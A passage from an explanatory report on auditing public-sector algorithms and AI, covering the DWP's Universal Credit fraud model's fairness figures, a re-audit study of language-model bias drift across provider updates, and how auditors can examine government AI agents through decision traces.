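| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
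| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 for the oldest group comes from very few people. The group made up only 0.1% of the data, because most pensioners can't claim Universal Credit. Still, the model can't flag more than 100% of the oldest group's requests, so a figure of 49 means it flagged at most about 2% of requests from people aged 35 to 44.

DWP judged a result good if both ratios were above 1 or both were below 1. The model flagged people under 35 more often than the comparison group, and officials also refused more of their flagged requests. Both ratios were below 1 for couples and for people who reported an illness, so DWP called those results good too. It found the results for people over 45 and non-UK nationals inconsistent, admitted the model was not working as well as expected, and promised to retrain it. But it decided to keep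 using the model and described concerns about discrimination as minimal, partly because an official makes every decision and the usual delay is one day.

This test is weaker than it looks. The National Audit Office explains the aim as flagging each group at a rate that matches its level of fraud. Multiplying the two ratios shows how often officials found fraud through the model in one group relative to its comparison group. For couples the result is 0.83 × 0.24, or about 0.2, so a model that met this aim would have flagged couples about a fifth as often as single people, but this one flagged them 83% as often. For non-UK nationals the result is about 2.2, very close to the model's flagging ratio of 2.27. By the stated aim, the model did badly on couples and well on non-UK nationals, which is nearly the reverse of what DWP concluded.

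That doesn't make the model fair to people from abroad. Honest non-UK nationals were still more than twice as likely as honest UK nationals to have their money delayed, because the model flagged more non-UK nationals and its flags on them were right no more often. Accurate flags and an equal burden on honest people are different goals, and an auditor needs to say which one a department is supposed to meet.

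The refusals are also imperfect evidence. DWP counts every one as a correct referral, but an honest claimant who can't find the right document may be refused too. If that happens more often in some groups, the model's flags will look more accurate for those groups than they are.

British equality law lists nine protected characteristics, but DWP could assess only age. Claimants don't have to answer its equality questions, and DWP won't analyse a characteristic unless at least 70% of the people concerned have answered. Too few of the people the model flagged had done so. The 70% rule is a reasonable protection against misleading results, but it left race, sex, disability and five other characteristics untested. Amnesty International argued, in evidence to the committee quoted by Trendall, that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination. Repeating the analysis each year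 won't make the missing tests possible unless DWP collects better data, for example by surveying a sample of the people whose requests the model flags.

### Small savings and an unclear comparison

DWP estimates that the model saved £4.4 million in its first three years. Officials refused around 7,000 flagged requests in that time, so the saving was about £630 per refusal. DWP can't say what the model cost because it does not separate this from its other spending on data analytics. DWP estimated that all its work against fraud saved £4.5 billion over the same three years, so the model contributed about 0.1%.

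DWP argues that its controls as a whole prevented far more fraud than the model caught directly. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) reports that DWP's estimate of fraud and error in advances fell from £20–85 million in 2021–22 to £0–60 million in 2024–25. Those ranges overlap, so they do not show how far fraud fell or how much of the fall came from the model. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that the small savings raise doubts about whether the tool is proportionate.

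The main evidence in the model's favour is a comparison with a control sample. Officials refused flagged requests 2.9 times as often as requests in the sample, which the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) describes as a combination of low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that means half of each, and DWP simply counted the refusals, the ratio could not exceed 2, because even if officials had refused none of the low-risk half, the sample's refusal rate would be half the rate for flagged requests. DWP must have weighted the results or drawn the same percentage of requests from each group. It does not explain which, and the NAO repeated the figure of about three without explaining it.

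Fraud and error made up at most £60 million, or 7.5%, of the £0.8 billion that DWP paid in advances. If the sample represents all requests and flagged requests were fraudulent 2.9 times as often, at most about 22% of flagged requests were fraudulent. This estimate is rough because it treats a share of the money as a share of the requests, but it suggests that officials approved at least three-quarters of the flagged requests. The people who made those requests probably each waited an extra day and had to find extra evidence. Someone asking for an advance may have no money for food that day, but the harm to each person is still far smaller than in the Australian case, so a longer interval between audits is easier to defend.

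### The 2026 accounts audit

The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), published in July, does not mention the model or machine learning. It is a financial audit, mainly of how much of DWP's benefit spending was irregular. It reports estimated overpayments of £9.9 billion and qualifies the auditor's opinion on the accounts for the 38th year in a row. The auditor has treated errors as material once they reach about 1% of spending, which for DWP is well over £1 billion. The model saved £4.4 million in three years, which is far too little to matter on that scale. A delayed payment to an honest claimant doesn't count as an error in the accounts.

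The auditors are now examining Universal Credit's fraud controls with DWP, and that work might cover the model. But the work is meant to help the auditor decide how much fraud and error to treat as material in future, possibly more than 1%.

The committee's attention also moved to other matters. In May 2026 its chair wrote to DWP asking for more information on the target for overpayments, officials' own errors and data sharing with the Department for Education, but not on the model, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Chair to the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

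DWP's earlier promises still had some effect. Trendall reported in April that DWP would describe the retraining in an "effectiveness assessment" later in the year. The Department for Work and Pensions (2026) wrote to the committee about that assessment on 10 July, and the committee published the letter on 3 September. The best evidence that retraining worked would come from comparing the same ratios for the same groups before and after it, with the date of the change.

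Members of Parliament have struggled to get yearly figures in other ways. In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals DWP had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records DWP's reply, which gave no figures and said that DWP does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. That is consistent with the model's design, since the model refers requests to an official for review before payment, but Spencer did not learn how many people the model had affected.

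### What the repeated scrutiny achieved

Before 2022, almost nothing about the model was public. There is now an account of how it works, a table of disparities, a savings figure and a commitment to retrain it. DWP resisted publishing some of this but gave way after the committee had asked several times. A single audit in 2022 could not have obtained the 2024 analysis, which didn't yet exist, and nobody would have returned to ask for it.

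Other watchdogs can also use the record, with mixed results. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into possible discrimination by the model. After seeing confidential information from DWP, it was satisfied that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. It closed the case in August 2026, relying partly on DWP's fairness assessment and an NAO report on the accounts, according to IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). Yet a model that isn't given people's nationality can still flag foreigners more often because of other details in their claims, and DWP's figures show that this one did. Those figures don't separate EU citizens from other non-UK nationals, so they can't be used to check the IMA's finding that EU citizens face no increased risk.

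Yearly audit works best when each year's figures can be compared with the last. DWP tests a random sample of benefit claims every year, so the NAO can report that Universal Credit overpayments fell from 12.4% of spending in 2023–24 to 9.7% and then 8.5%. The fairness analyses are not yet comparable. The 2024 analysis included disability and marital status, but the 2025 version instead covers reported illness and joint claims, which DWP warns against treating as substitutes for the protected characteristics. DWP also calls its method experimental and expects to change it.

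The arrangement's weakness is that nobody has to keep examining the model, and an audit office has good reasons to move on from one that saves so little money. In October 2026 the NAO published *DWP's approach to innovation*, a study based on six examples from across the department. It describes, among other work, AI that helps keep child maintenance payments flowing and AI that helps produce staff training materials.

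DWP's newer models may need the attention more. In October 2025 it had four others in development. It had been working on three of them since 2022–23, and these look for undeclared savings, partners and self-employment earnings. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, based on internal documents the campaign group obtained, reports that DWP's analyses of its pilot models had also found disparities. DWP expected to decide in 2025–26 whether to deploy the four models.

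The fourth is meant to help find and correct errors in existing claims. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that DWP was testing a model in November 2026 to choose Universal Credit claims for review, and this is probably the same one. DWP says staff will make all the decisions. But it carried out 924,000 of these reviews in 2024–25, and claimants who don't send their evidence within two weeks can have their payments suspended. A false alarm could therefore do someone much more harm than a day's delay.

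DWP already selects some claims for these reviews at random. If it published results by group for both random and model-selected claims from the first year, auditors could check the new model without waiting another three years for figures.

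## The same language models audited twice, a year apart

Unlike DWP, a public body that rents a language model doesn't decide when the model changes, so an audit of the model can become inaccurate even though the body has changed nothing. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), a study from the Technical University of Munich, measured this by running the same fairness audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests to models from five providers.

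Researchers already knew that a model can change while its name stays the same. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences in how they handled mathematics, sensitive questions and computer code. OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated them. Facchini wanted to know how such changes affect an audit that someone already relies on.

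A New York City law requires employers who use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotion to get an independent bias audit first, and they can't rely on it for more than one year, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. SHRM's *NYC Clarifies Who and What Is Covered Under AI Bias Law* reports that this duty falls on the employer, not the tool's vendor, so employers have to answer for software that another company may be changing. The state's comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Even if the city enforced the law strictly, the law would still depend on a tool behaving much the same for a year.

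### One pitch, 216 founders

Each request described the model as an experienced venture capitalist and included a short pitch for an AI tool that teaches languages. The model had to decide whether to invest and, if so, how many euros. In the main comparison, only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied.

Facchini created 216 founders by pairing each of 36 names with each of six universities where the founder had studied. The names came from six groups (White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma), and half were women's. The universities were Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, plus a lower-ranked one in each of the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so Facchini submitted each founder 25 times, for a total of 5,400 requests per model in each round.

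A consistent difference in funding between founders must then come from the name or the university. Facchini focused on the extra money that went to graduates of the elite universities. The study does not call this premium unfair, because an elite degree is not a protected characteristic and investors may have good reasons to value one. The preference was large and could be tracked from one year to the next.

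Choosing start-ups is very different from deciding benefit claims, and the size of the premium is not evidence about any government system. But the arrangement is similar whenever a public body relies on an audit of a model that its supplier controls.

### Measuring the premium

The study measures the premium with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual amounts spread around the average). In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave elite graduates €16,950 more on average, with a standard deviation of about €36,000, so d was 0.47.

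If the amounts followed a bell curve, a d of 0.47 would mean that a randomly chosen elite graduate got more than a randomly chosen other founder about 63% of the time. With no premium, that figure would be 50%. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

Dividing by the spread lets us compare models that offer very different sums. But it also means d can rise while the gap in euros shrinks, if the model's offers become more alike.

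### A smaller premium under the same name

GPT-4.1 was the only one of the four models from 2025 that Facchini could audit again under the same name and in the same way. He requested the same dated version in both rounds, using byte-for-byte identical prompts. A year later, d had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37, and the gap had narrowed to €12,966. A preference for French over White American names, with a d of 0.30 in 2025, had disappeared. Compared with having studied in the United States, the penalty for having studied in China had shrunk by 60%, and the penalty for having studied in Britain had shrunk by 79%.

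GPT-4.1's elite premium was almost the same five weeks later, at 0.38, which makes it less likely that the drop was just ordinary variation.

The nine effects that Facchini measured probably changed as a group between the two years, since chance would not easily explain their combined difference (p = 0.005). The drop in the elite premium from 0.47 to 0.37 is less certain. It is statistically significant if all 5,400 requests are treated as separate observations, but the audit used only 36 names, and a model's response may depend on the particular name. When Facchini treated the names as the independent observations, none of the nine changes was significant by itself after correcting for the number of tests.

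Almost all of the drop came from the American universities. The premium for Harvard over Utah fell from €29,269 to €17,629, while the premiums for Oxford over Sussex and for Tsinghua over Harbin barely moved. This breakdown was exploratory, but if it is right, an auditor who had tested only British universities would have reported a stable elite premium.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say why GPT-4.1's answers changed. Facchini's software did not record which model served the requests in 2025, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far, so the only evidence of which model answered in that round is the code that sent the requests. OpenAI could have changed the systems around the model, which would be version drift, or replaced the model itself, which would be product drift. OpenAI writes in *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* that it may update the configuration of its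 infrastructure a few times a year. Such an update would fit the result, but no document shows that one affected GPT-4.1 between the two rounds.

Two newer models' results changed more in five weeks than GPT-4.1's had in a year. The premium in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 in September to 0.88 in October, well outside September's margin of error of 0.66 to 0.77, and the gap in euros nearly doubled. In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the premium halved from 0.34 to 0.17, although that model had been unstable within a single run in September. Facchini repeated the audit of each model only once, so it is unclear how much a model normally varies between runs. Even if Anthropic changed nothing, an auditor who had tested Claude on one day in September would have reported a figure that looked much more precise than it was.

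### The models that disappeared

The other three models from 2025 were withdrawn within nine months of the first audit. Mistral retired Mistral Large 2411, and Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash. Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, removed DeepSeek-V3.1 from the shared service that Facchini had used. The study compared all four original models with newer ones from the same developers.

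| Developer | Older and newer model | Elite gap in euros | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12,966 → 24,987 | 0.37 → 0.34 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 32,141 → 21,051 | 0.42 → 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 31,421 → 75,055 | 0.24 → 0.77 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2411, Mistral Large 2512 | 24,084 → 19,691 | 0.23 → 0.51 |

Every model favoured elite graduates. In October 2026 Facchini also tested six models on six pitches, from bookkeeping software to second-hand children's clothes, and found a clear premium in 33 of the 36 combinations. The three exceptions all involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

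The size of the bias is harder to compare. Mistral's gap in euros shrank, but its d more than doubled because the newer model's offers varied much less. OpenAI's gap nearly doubled, while its d fell slightly. An auditor who assumed that either measure was unchanged in the new models would have been wrong about at least one company.

OpenAI's two models are the only pair in the table that Facchini tested on the same day. The other comparisons can't separate the effect of switching to a new model from anything else that changed over the year. The overall pattern of effects differed between the old and new models in all four pairs, but the change in the elite premium was significant after the study's strictest correction only for DeepSeek.

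DeepSeek's bias also changed form. Both DeepSeek models gave some founders no funding, so an elite degree could help by making funding more likely or by increasing the amount. The percentages below are calculated from the overall funding rate and the difference between the groups, both of which Facchini reports.

| | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Elite graduates funded | 62% | 91% |
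| Other founders funded | 56% | 57% |
| Extra for elite graduates, among funded founders | €30,435 | €9,403 |
| Overall elite gap, counting refusals as zero | €31,421 | €75,055 |

An auditor who measured only how much money funded founders received would have found that the bias fell by about two-thirds between the older model and the newer one, even though the overall gap more than doubled. Unequal decisions about whom to fund made up roughly 43% of the older model's overall gap and 91% of the newer one's. A re-audit that repeats last year's measure can therefore miss a bias that has shifted to another part of the decision. A benefits agency could have the same problem if its auditors compared the size of payments but not who was refused.

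### How much warning providers give

Facchini also examined the public documents and contracts of the five model developers and Together AI as of 29 October 2026. The minimum notice these companies promise before retiring a generally available model ranges from none to six months.

| Company | Stated minimum notice | An example of what happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months |
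| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61 days |
| Together AI | 2 weeks, or 3 days for an upgrade | DeepSeek-V3.1: only the removal date is known |
| Google | none for stable models | Gemini 2.0 Flash: about 3½ months |

In the only two cases where Facchini could compare promised and actual notice, OpenAI and Mistral each gave half of what they had promised. OpenAI reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons, but gave no such reason for GPT-4.1. It did give six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists at least 60 days' notice for every retirement since 2024, so some providers do keep their promises, at least when they promise short notice.

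A customer would struggle to enforce any of these periods, because they appear in documentation that the companies can edit and none of the contracts Facchini read guarantees that a particular model will stay available or unchanged. Those contracts used standard public terms, though, and a large government buyer may be able to negotiate better ones.

A model's retirement date can also depend on who sells it. In a schedule published in June 2026, Microsoft planned to retire the same version of GPT-4.1 from its cloud on 14 October, three months before OpenAI's own shutdown date for the model.

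When Anthropic or Mistral retires a model, requests to it fail, so an agency using it is likely to notice. Google's replacement of Gemini 3.7 Flash was much less visible. Google released the model on 13 August 2026 and eight weeks later began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It recorded the switch in a public list of changes, dated the same day. An agency that had audited version 3.7 could have kept using the old name and getting answers from a model that nobody had audited.

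Even six months is much shorter than an Australian performance audit, so an agency would have to switch to a replacement model, or stop the service, before auditors could finish a full audit of the replacement. Any check before the switch has to be much smaller than a full audit.

### Why the bias outlasts the evidence

Facchini explains these results with a theory called evidence anchoring. A bias may belong to a single model, or a whole class of models may share it, perhaps because their developers train them on similar data. It also matters whether the organisation that is accountable for the system controls changes to the model.

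In the study, the bias is shared across the class of models, so it continues from one model to the next. An audit's findings, however, apply only to the model tested. The provider controls that model, and once the provider changes or replaces it, the evidence no longer applies, though nothing in the audit report indicates this. The organisation may go on defending its system with figures about a model it no longer uses.

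Facchini lists findings that would have counted against the theory: the bias disappearing in newer models, newer models showing the same effects as older ones, or providers being required to announce changes. The study found none of them. But the theory was finalised after the first two rounds of data, so those rounds are a weak test of it. Only the prediction that elite graduates would be favoured across different pitches was fixed in advance. The study also covers just one of the theory's four combinations of bias and control.

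An auditor can't use the theory to predict which biases belong to a whole class of models. In 2025, the elite premium and the preference for French names both looked like real features of GPT-4.1. The elite premium also appeared in every other model tested, but the preference for French names had disappeared from GPT-4.1 itself a year later. An auditor could have distinguished the two only by testing more models or waiting.

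Old audit findings can still be useful. A warning in September 2025 that these models favour elite graduates would have been correct for every successor, even though the numbers were out of date. But finding no bias in one model is little reason to trust the next, since the developer has trained it anew. An expired audit can therefore help an agency decide what to test, but it can't show that the agency's current system is fair.

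### Noticing a change in time

Facchini proposes that every response should identify the model that produced it. An agency that stored this record with each decision could later tell an auditor which version had handled which claims. The model name alone wouldn't be enough, because Claude's premium changed while the reported name stayed the same. OpenAI's documentation describes a more detailed marker, a "system fingerprint" that reflects the model's weights and the server configuration. The fingerprint also changes when the customer alters a request's settings, so an agency would need to record those too.

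Facchini also wants changes to a system to trigger new audits. The EU AI Act contains some triggers of this kind, and one proposal would have US agencies review systems after material changes. Such triggers work best for replacements and retirements, which usually have a public date. Version drift often has no such date, and sometimes even the provider doesn't know about it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes how infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them, affecting 16% of requests to one model at the peak.

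Customers can now check for changes themselves very cheaply. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model the single letter "x" and requests one token, a word or part of a word, in reply. Some services also return the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These vary a little from request to request, so the method compares their averages over several requests. If the averages shift by more than chance would explain, something has changed.

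Checking GPT-4.1 this way every hour would cost about 14 cents a year. Over more than four months, the researchers tracked 189 models as served by ten companies and found 37 likely changes. But only about 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, return the probabilities that this method needs. The 2026 method needs only the text of the reply. It searches for prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to produce either of two tokens, so that even a tiny change in the model alters how often each one appears.

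These tests detect that a model has changed, but not whether it has become less fair. They can also be too sensitive to serve as a legal trigger for a new audit. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) monitored several companies that served the same model, Kimi K2. Nearly every check of one company's service raised an alarm, while the service run by the model's developer showed no change. If every alarm required a full audit, an agency would have to start new audits of the first service before finishing earlier ones.

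A public body could run a short bias test between the alarm and the audit. At the prices that Chauvin and colleagues give for GPT-4.1, repeating Facchini's 5,400 requests would cost less than $10. The public body would also have to pay staff to design realistic test cases and interpret the results, but once they have done so, it would have little reason to wait a year before repeating the test.

The study also recommends auditing classes of models by testing for the same bias across a provider's successive versions. This would help buyers learn about persistent problems before they choose a model. It can't replace a test of the system in use, because an agency's own instructions, data and thresholds also affect the outcome. The DeepSeek result also shows that two models in a class can produce the same bias in very different ways.

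### Pinned versions and self-hosted models

An agency can avoid some changes by pinning, which means requesting one fixed version of a model instead of using a general name that always leads to the newest. Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy* warns that general names can bring "silent updates" and advises customers to pin a version. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* not to alter a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, under an existing name.

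Pinning has limits. Facchini requested a dated version of GPT-4.1 in both years, and the results still differed. Anthropic's promise doesn't cover the request routing, safety filters and sampling software around the model, which the company can update at any time. On 1 July 2026, for example, it relaunched Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. Providers also retire pinned versions, though some customers can pay to keep an old one running on capacity reserved for them. Together AI offers this for many models and OpenAI for some.

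If a developer has published a model's weights, an agency can run a copy on its own computers, and no provider can replace or retire that copy. The agency loses this protection if another company hosts the model. Of the 37 likely changes that Chauvin and colleagues found in their 2025 study, 34 were in models with published weights that other companies were hosting.

The agency's own technicians can still alter the model's behaviour by accident. Leshin and colleagues ran models on their own machines and made one change at a time. Switching the software that runs the model set off an alarm at the next check, and so did quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. A change trigger for a self-hosted system therefore has to cover routine IT work as well as new models, though the agency at least knows when that work happens.

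Self-hosting also takes money and staff, and old models lose outside support. In May 2026, Duke University switched off a Mistral model it ran itself because few people used it and other work needed the hardware, according to Duke's *The on-prem model of Mistral is no longer available* (2026). In GitLab's *[Release Note] Deprecation of Early Mistral Models*, the software company tells customers they may keep using certain older models on their own machines but will no longer get technical help.

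An agency might accept these drawbacks for a system that decides who gets paid, because an audit of a frozen model stays accurate for longer. But freezing the model would not have prevented the Australian fault, which began when the software was not updated after a change in the law.

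## Language-model agents in public administration: what an auditor has to examine

Even if a public body freezes a model on its own computers, it may not know what an agent built on that model will do. The agent's next step depends on the file it has read and on what another department's system sends back, so it can handle two similar cases differently. Auditors therefore have to examine what the agent did in particular cases, as well as how the model performs in tests.

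### Agents in use, on trial and still on paper

*Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) warns that agents are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. The group's members come from several governments, each already facing this problem in its own systems.

Some government offices use agents, but there is much less evidence of agents deciding citizens' cases on their own. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has made agents available to all its employees for voluntary use on multi-step tasks. Staff build their own workflows for jobs such as product reviews and inspections, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Deploys Agentic AI to Assist Regulatory Reviews*. A spokesperson called the tool "exploratory" and said the agents do not make regulatory decisions. An auditor could find this harder to examine than one large system, because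 each employee may have designed a slightly different agent.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began introducing AI agents from the software company Salesforce in late 2025, after losing a quarter of its workforce that year. The agents are for the agency's lawyers, taxpayer advocates and appeals staff (Axios, *IRS deploys AI agents*, 2025). A Salesforce executive said they are not allowed to make final decisions or pay out money (KTVU, *IRS to roll out Salesforce AI agents following workforce reduction*). These limits are meaningful, but the supplier is the source for them, so an auditor would want to test them.

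In October 2025 Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement launched AutoGov, a function of the emirate's public services app that renews licences, pays utility bills and schedules routine medical appointments without users having to ask. The department reports that the app has 3.8 million users and calls AutoGov an AI public servant (Department of Government Enablement, 2025). But ordinary software can also renew a licence on its due date, so an auditor would first have to find out which steps a language model chooses and which follow fixed rules.

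The federal government of the United Arab Emirates has the largest plan, announced in April 2026, for agents to deliver half of its services within two years, according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI in two years* (2026). Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The first four agents, which the Dubai Media Office announced at a government retreat, sound more modest. They are for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support, and the customer service agent helps staff respond faster, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Rolls Out 4 AI Agents to Speed Procurement, Audits, and Support*. An auditor can't tell from a goal such as faster purchasing whether the agent can place an order. Most of the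 programme has yet to be delivered. Noqta's *UAE Starts the Clock on Agentic Government* (2026) reports that officials met in August to begin its scheduled delivery.

Other projects are trials. The UK government wants to test agents that help people with jobs and training, and that might later update people's addresses across several services when they move. It could roll these out nationally from late 2027. Anthropic, which supplies the model, says the first use will be employment support. Missouri and the US health department are testing a Google service that leaves consequential decisions to staff, according to EconoTimes' *Google Starts Private Preview of AI Service for Select U.S. Agencies* (2026).

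An auditor cannot tell from a label such as "AI-powered" whether a system is an agent. In September 2026, the White House launched the website America.gov and ordered agencies to integrate many of their services with it (Robles, 2026, *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door*). Such a site is an agent if it fills in a form, queries another agency and submits the result, but not if it only directs people to the right form.

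Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the language-model agents used in public administration. US agencies disclosed about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, most of them not yet in full operation, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Those figures don't separate agents from other AI, so an auditor may have to start by asking the IT department which software accounts can read or change records without a person logging in.

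### Approval at the start, little supervision afterwards

For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials (three federal, two state and one municipal) about how their agencies supervise digital projects.

Officials sought approval from the data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility units when they started a project, used a new kind of data, moved from a prototype to wider use or added a feature. Those units could veto a project. But supervision generally stopped once they had approved a system or a department had put it into use. Few of the organisations had logging or oversight requirements specific to AI, and only one official described an AI governance body with formal authority.

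The events the officials named do not include a provider replacing its model. The department's staff would have added no feature and used no new data, so they might not think to ask for approval again. They might also prefer to treat a borderline change as routine maintenance, since several officials described the approval process as adversarial and some had cut back their projects before the compliance units saw them.

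Schmitz and colleagues argue that agents make this worse because they produce too many events for an operating department to refer each one to a separate compliance unit. Some of the supervision therefore has to move to the staff whose work the agent supports. The officials interviewed said that employees outside the digital units already have heavy workloads and see overseeing imperfect tools as a further burden.

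The evidence is thin. All six officials had taken a course on AI in the public sector that the lead researcher coordinated, so they probably knew more about it than most of their colleagues. They described existing digital projects, and the conclusions about agents are the researchers' own. Still, the central finding fits the European parallel audit, in which fewer than half of the countries had any mechanism for monitoring the results of AI projects.

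Auditors have little research on language-model agents in government to draw on so far. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) examined 91 of the most-cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025. None studied an agent in use. Eleven studied general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, and 50 gave too little detail to identify the kind of system. Papers take years to collect citations and language-model agents only began to appear in 2023, so the sample may miss newer studies. Even the review's own example of a government agent, Estonia's Bürokratt, is a rule-based chatbot whose developers are still adding a language model that can query government data.

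The review argues that agents require supervision while they run. An official can check each output of an ordinary chatbot before using it, but an agent may already have acted in three departments' systems by the time anyone looks, so a useful check has to happen earlier. This is a convincing argument about preventing harm, though it rests partly on the same team's German study. Somebody still has to examine the trace afterwards to find out why an agent went wrong, who lost money and whether the live supervision worked.

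### One housing-benefit case, step by step

Suppose a city uses an agent to process changes in housing benefit. The full benefit is €500 a month, and the city deducts 40 cents for every euro of monthly income above €1,000. A tenant earning €1,500 therefore gets €300. In March she reports online that her employer has cut her hours and she now earns €1,200, and she attaches a payslip. Her benefit should rise to €420.

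The agent opens her file and reads her message. It requests her income from the tax agency's system and receives January's figure, €1,500, because employers' reports arrive some weeks late. It drafts a decision to leave the benefit at €300 and passes the draft to a second agent, which writes a letter. An official approves the letter, and the second agent sends it.

The letter says that the city has checked the tenant's income with the tax agency, that her income is €1,500, and that her benefit will stay the same. If auditors have only this decision, they would pass the case, because they can confirm that the city used the right formula, that €500 minus 40% of €500 is €300, that an official approved the result, and that the tenant got her answer within two days.

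Auditors who checked with the tax agency months later might find that her March income was €1,200 and that the decision was wrong. But they still wouldn't know whether the agent had misread the payslip, the tax agency had sent bad data or the provider had changed the model, and each would need a different remedy. The table shows what a full trace could add.

| Part of the trace | What it contains here | What an auditor can conclude |
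|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Since 2 March: if the claimant and the tax agency disagree, use the tax agency's figure | The city had dropped an earlier instruction to ask the claimant for evidence |
| Model version | The same dated version as in January | A replaced model is an unlikely cause |
| Permissions | Can read entire tax records and change any payment | The agent has more access than this task needs |
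| Data read | The tenant's message and her January income, but not the payslip | The best evidence was in the file, unread |
| Tools called | One income query, which did not specify a month | The same query could return old figures in other cases |
| Hand-offs | The second agent received the amount without its date | The approving official could not see that the figure was old |
| Human approvals | Approved nine seconds after the letter opened | The official probably did not check the file |

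The main cause is the instruction of 2 March, which someone at the city wrote. Correcting it will help future claimants, and auditors can help earlier ones by searching the traces for every case since that date in which the two income figures disagreed. In the Australian penalties case, staff had to work backwards from code and scattered records to learn why the system had penalised someone. With good traces, the city could have a list of affected tenants the same day.

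A trace can also expose a fault behind a correct decision. If the tenant had been mistaken and still earned €1,500, the agent would have reached the right answer by the same bad method. The excessive permissions are a fault too, although they harmed nobody in this case.

A single approval made in nine seconds is only weak evidence that the official didn't review the case properly, since they might have studied the file earlier. A median of nine seconds over several hundred approvals would be much stronger evidence.

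If the trace includes everything the other systems sent back, auditors can also rerun the case on a test copy of the agent, using the recorded tax data instead of the live connection. They could then see whether a new instruction or a newer model leads to the right result. The agent may act differently each time, so one successful rerun proves little, but twenty would be informative.

### What a trace leaves out

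Many agents write an explanation of what they are doing, but Rystrøm and colleagues warn that even a persuasive explanation may not reflect the real basis for a model's output. An auditor should therefore give most weight to what other software recorded, such as which file the agent opened and what it sent to the payment system.

The operator's records may be incomplete, even where the law requires logs. Auditors can check them against records that someone else keeps. If the city's traces show 9,800 queries to the tax agency in March and the tax agency counted 10,050, the auditors know that 250 are missing from the city's traces and can ask why. This check doesn't work if both sets of records come from the same supplier's software.

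Some of the work leaves no electronic record. Schmitz and colleagues advise designers of oversight tools not to assume they can observe a whole process, because many agencies still use old systems and partly manual procedures. For example, an official may have phoned the tenant about the payslip and kept no note of the call.

An auditor cannot tell from a trace alone whether an instruction is lawful. In this example, the agent did what the city told it to, but the auditor has to read the housing-benefit rules to know whether the city may prefer an old tax record to a new payslip.

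### How many traces an auditor has to read

Suppose the city's agent handles 100,000 changes a year and each trace takes 20 minutes to review. Reading them all would take more than 33,000 hours, so auditors will read a sample. Finding no problems in that sample is less reassuring than most people expect.

Let p be the share of cases that contain a fault. The chance that one randomly chosen case is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that n cases are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, auditors can rule out a fault rate with 95% confidence if a clean sample would occur no more than 5% of the time at that rate. The highest rate they can't rule out is therefore the one that satisfies

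(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

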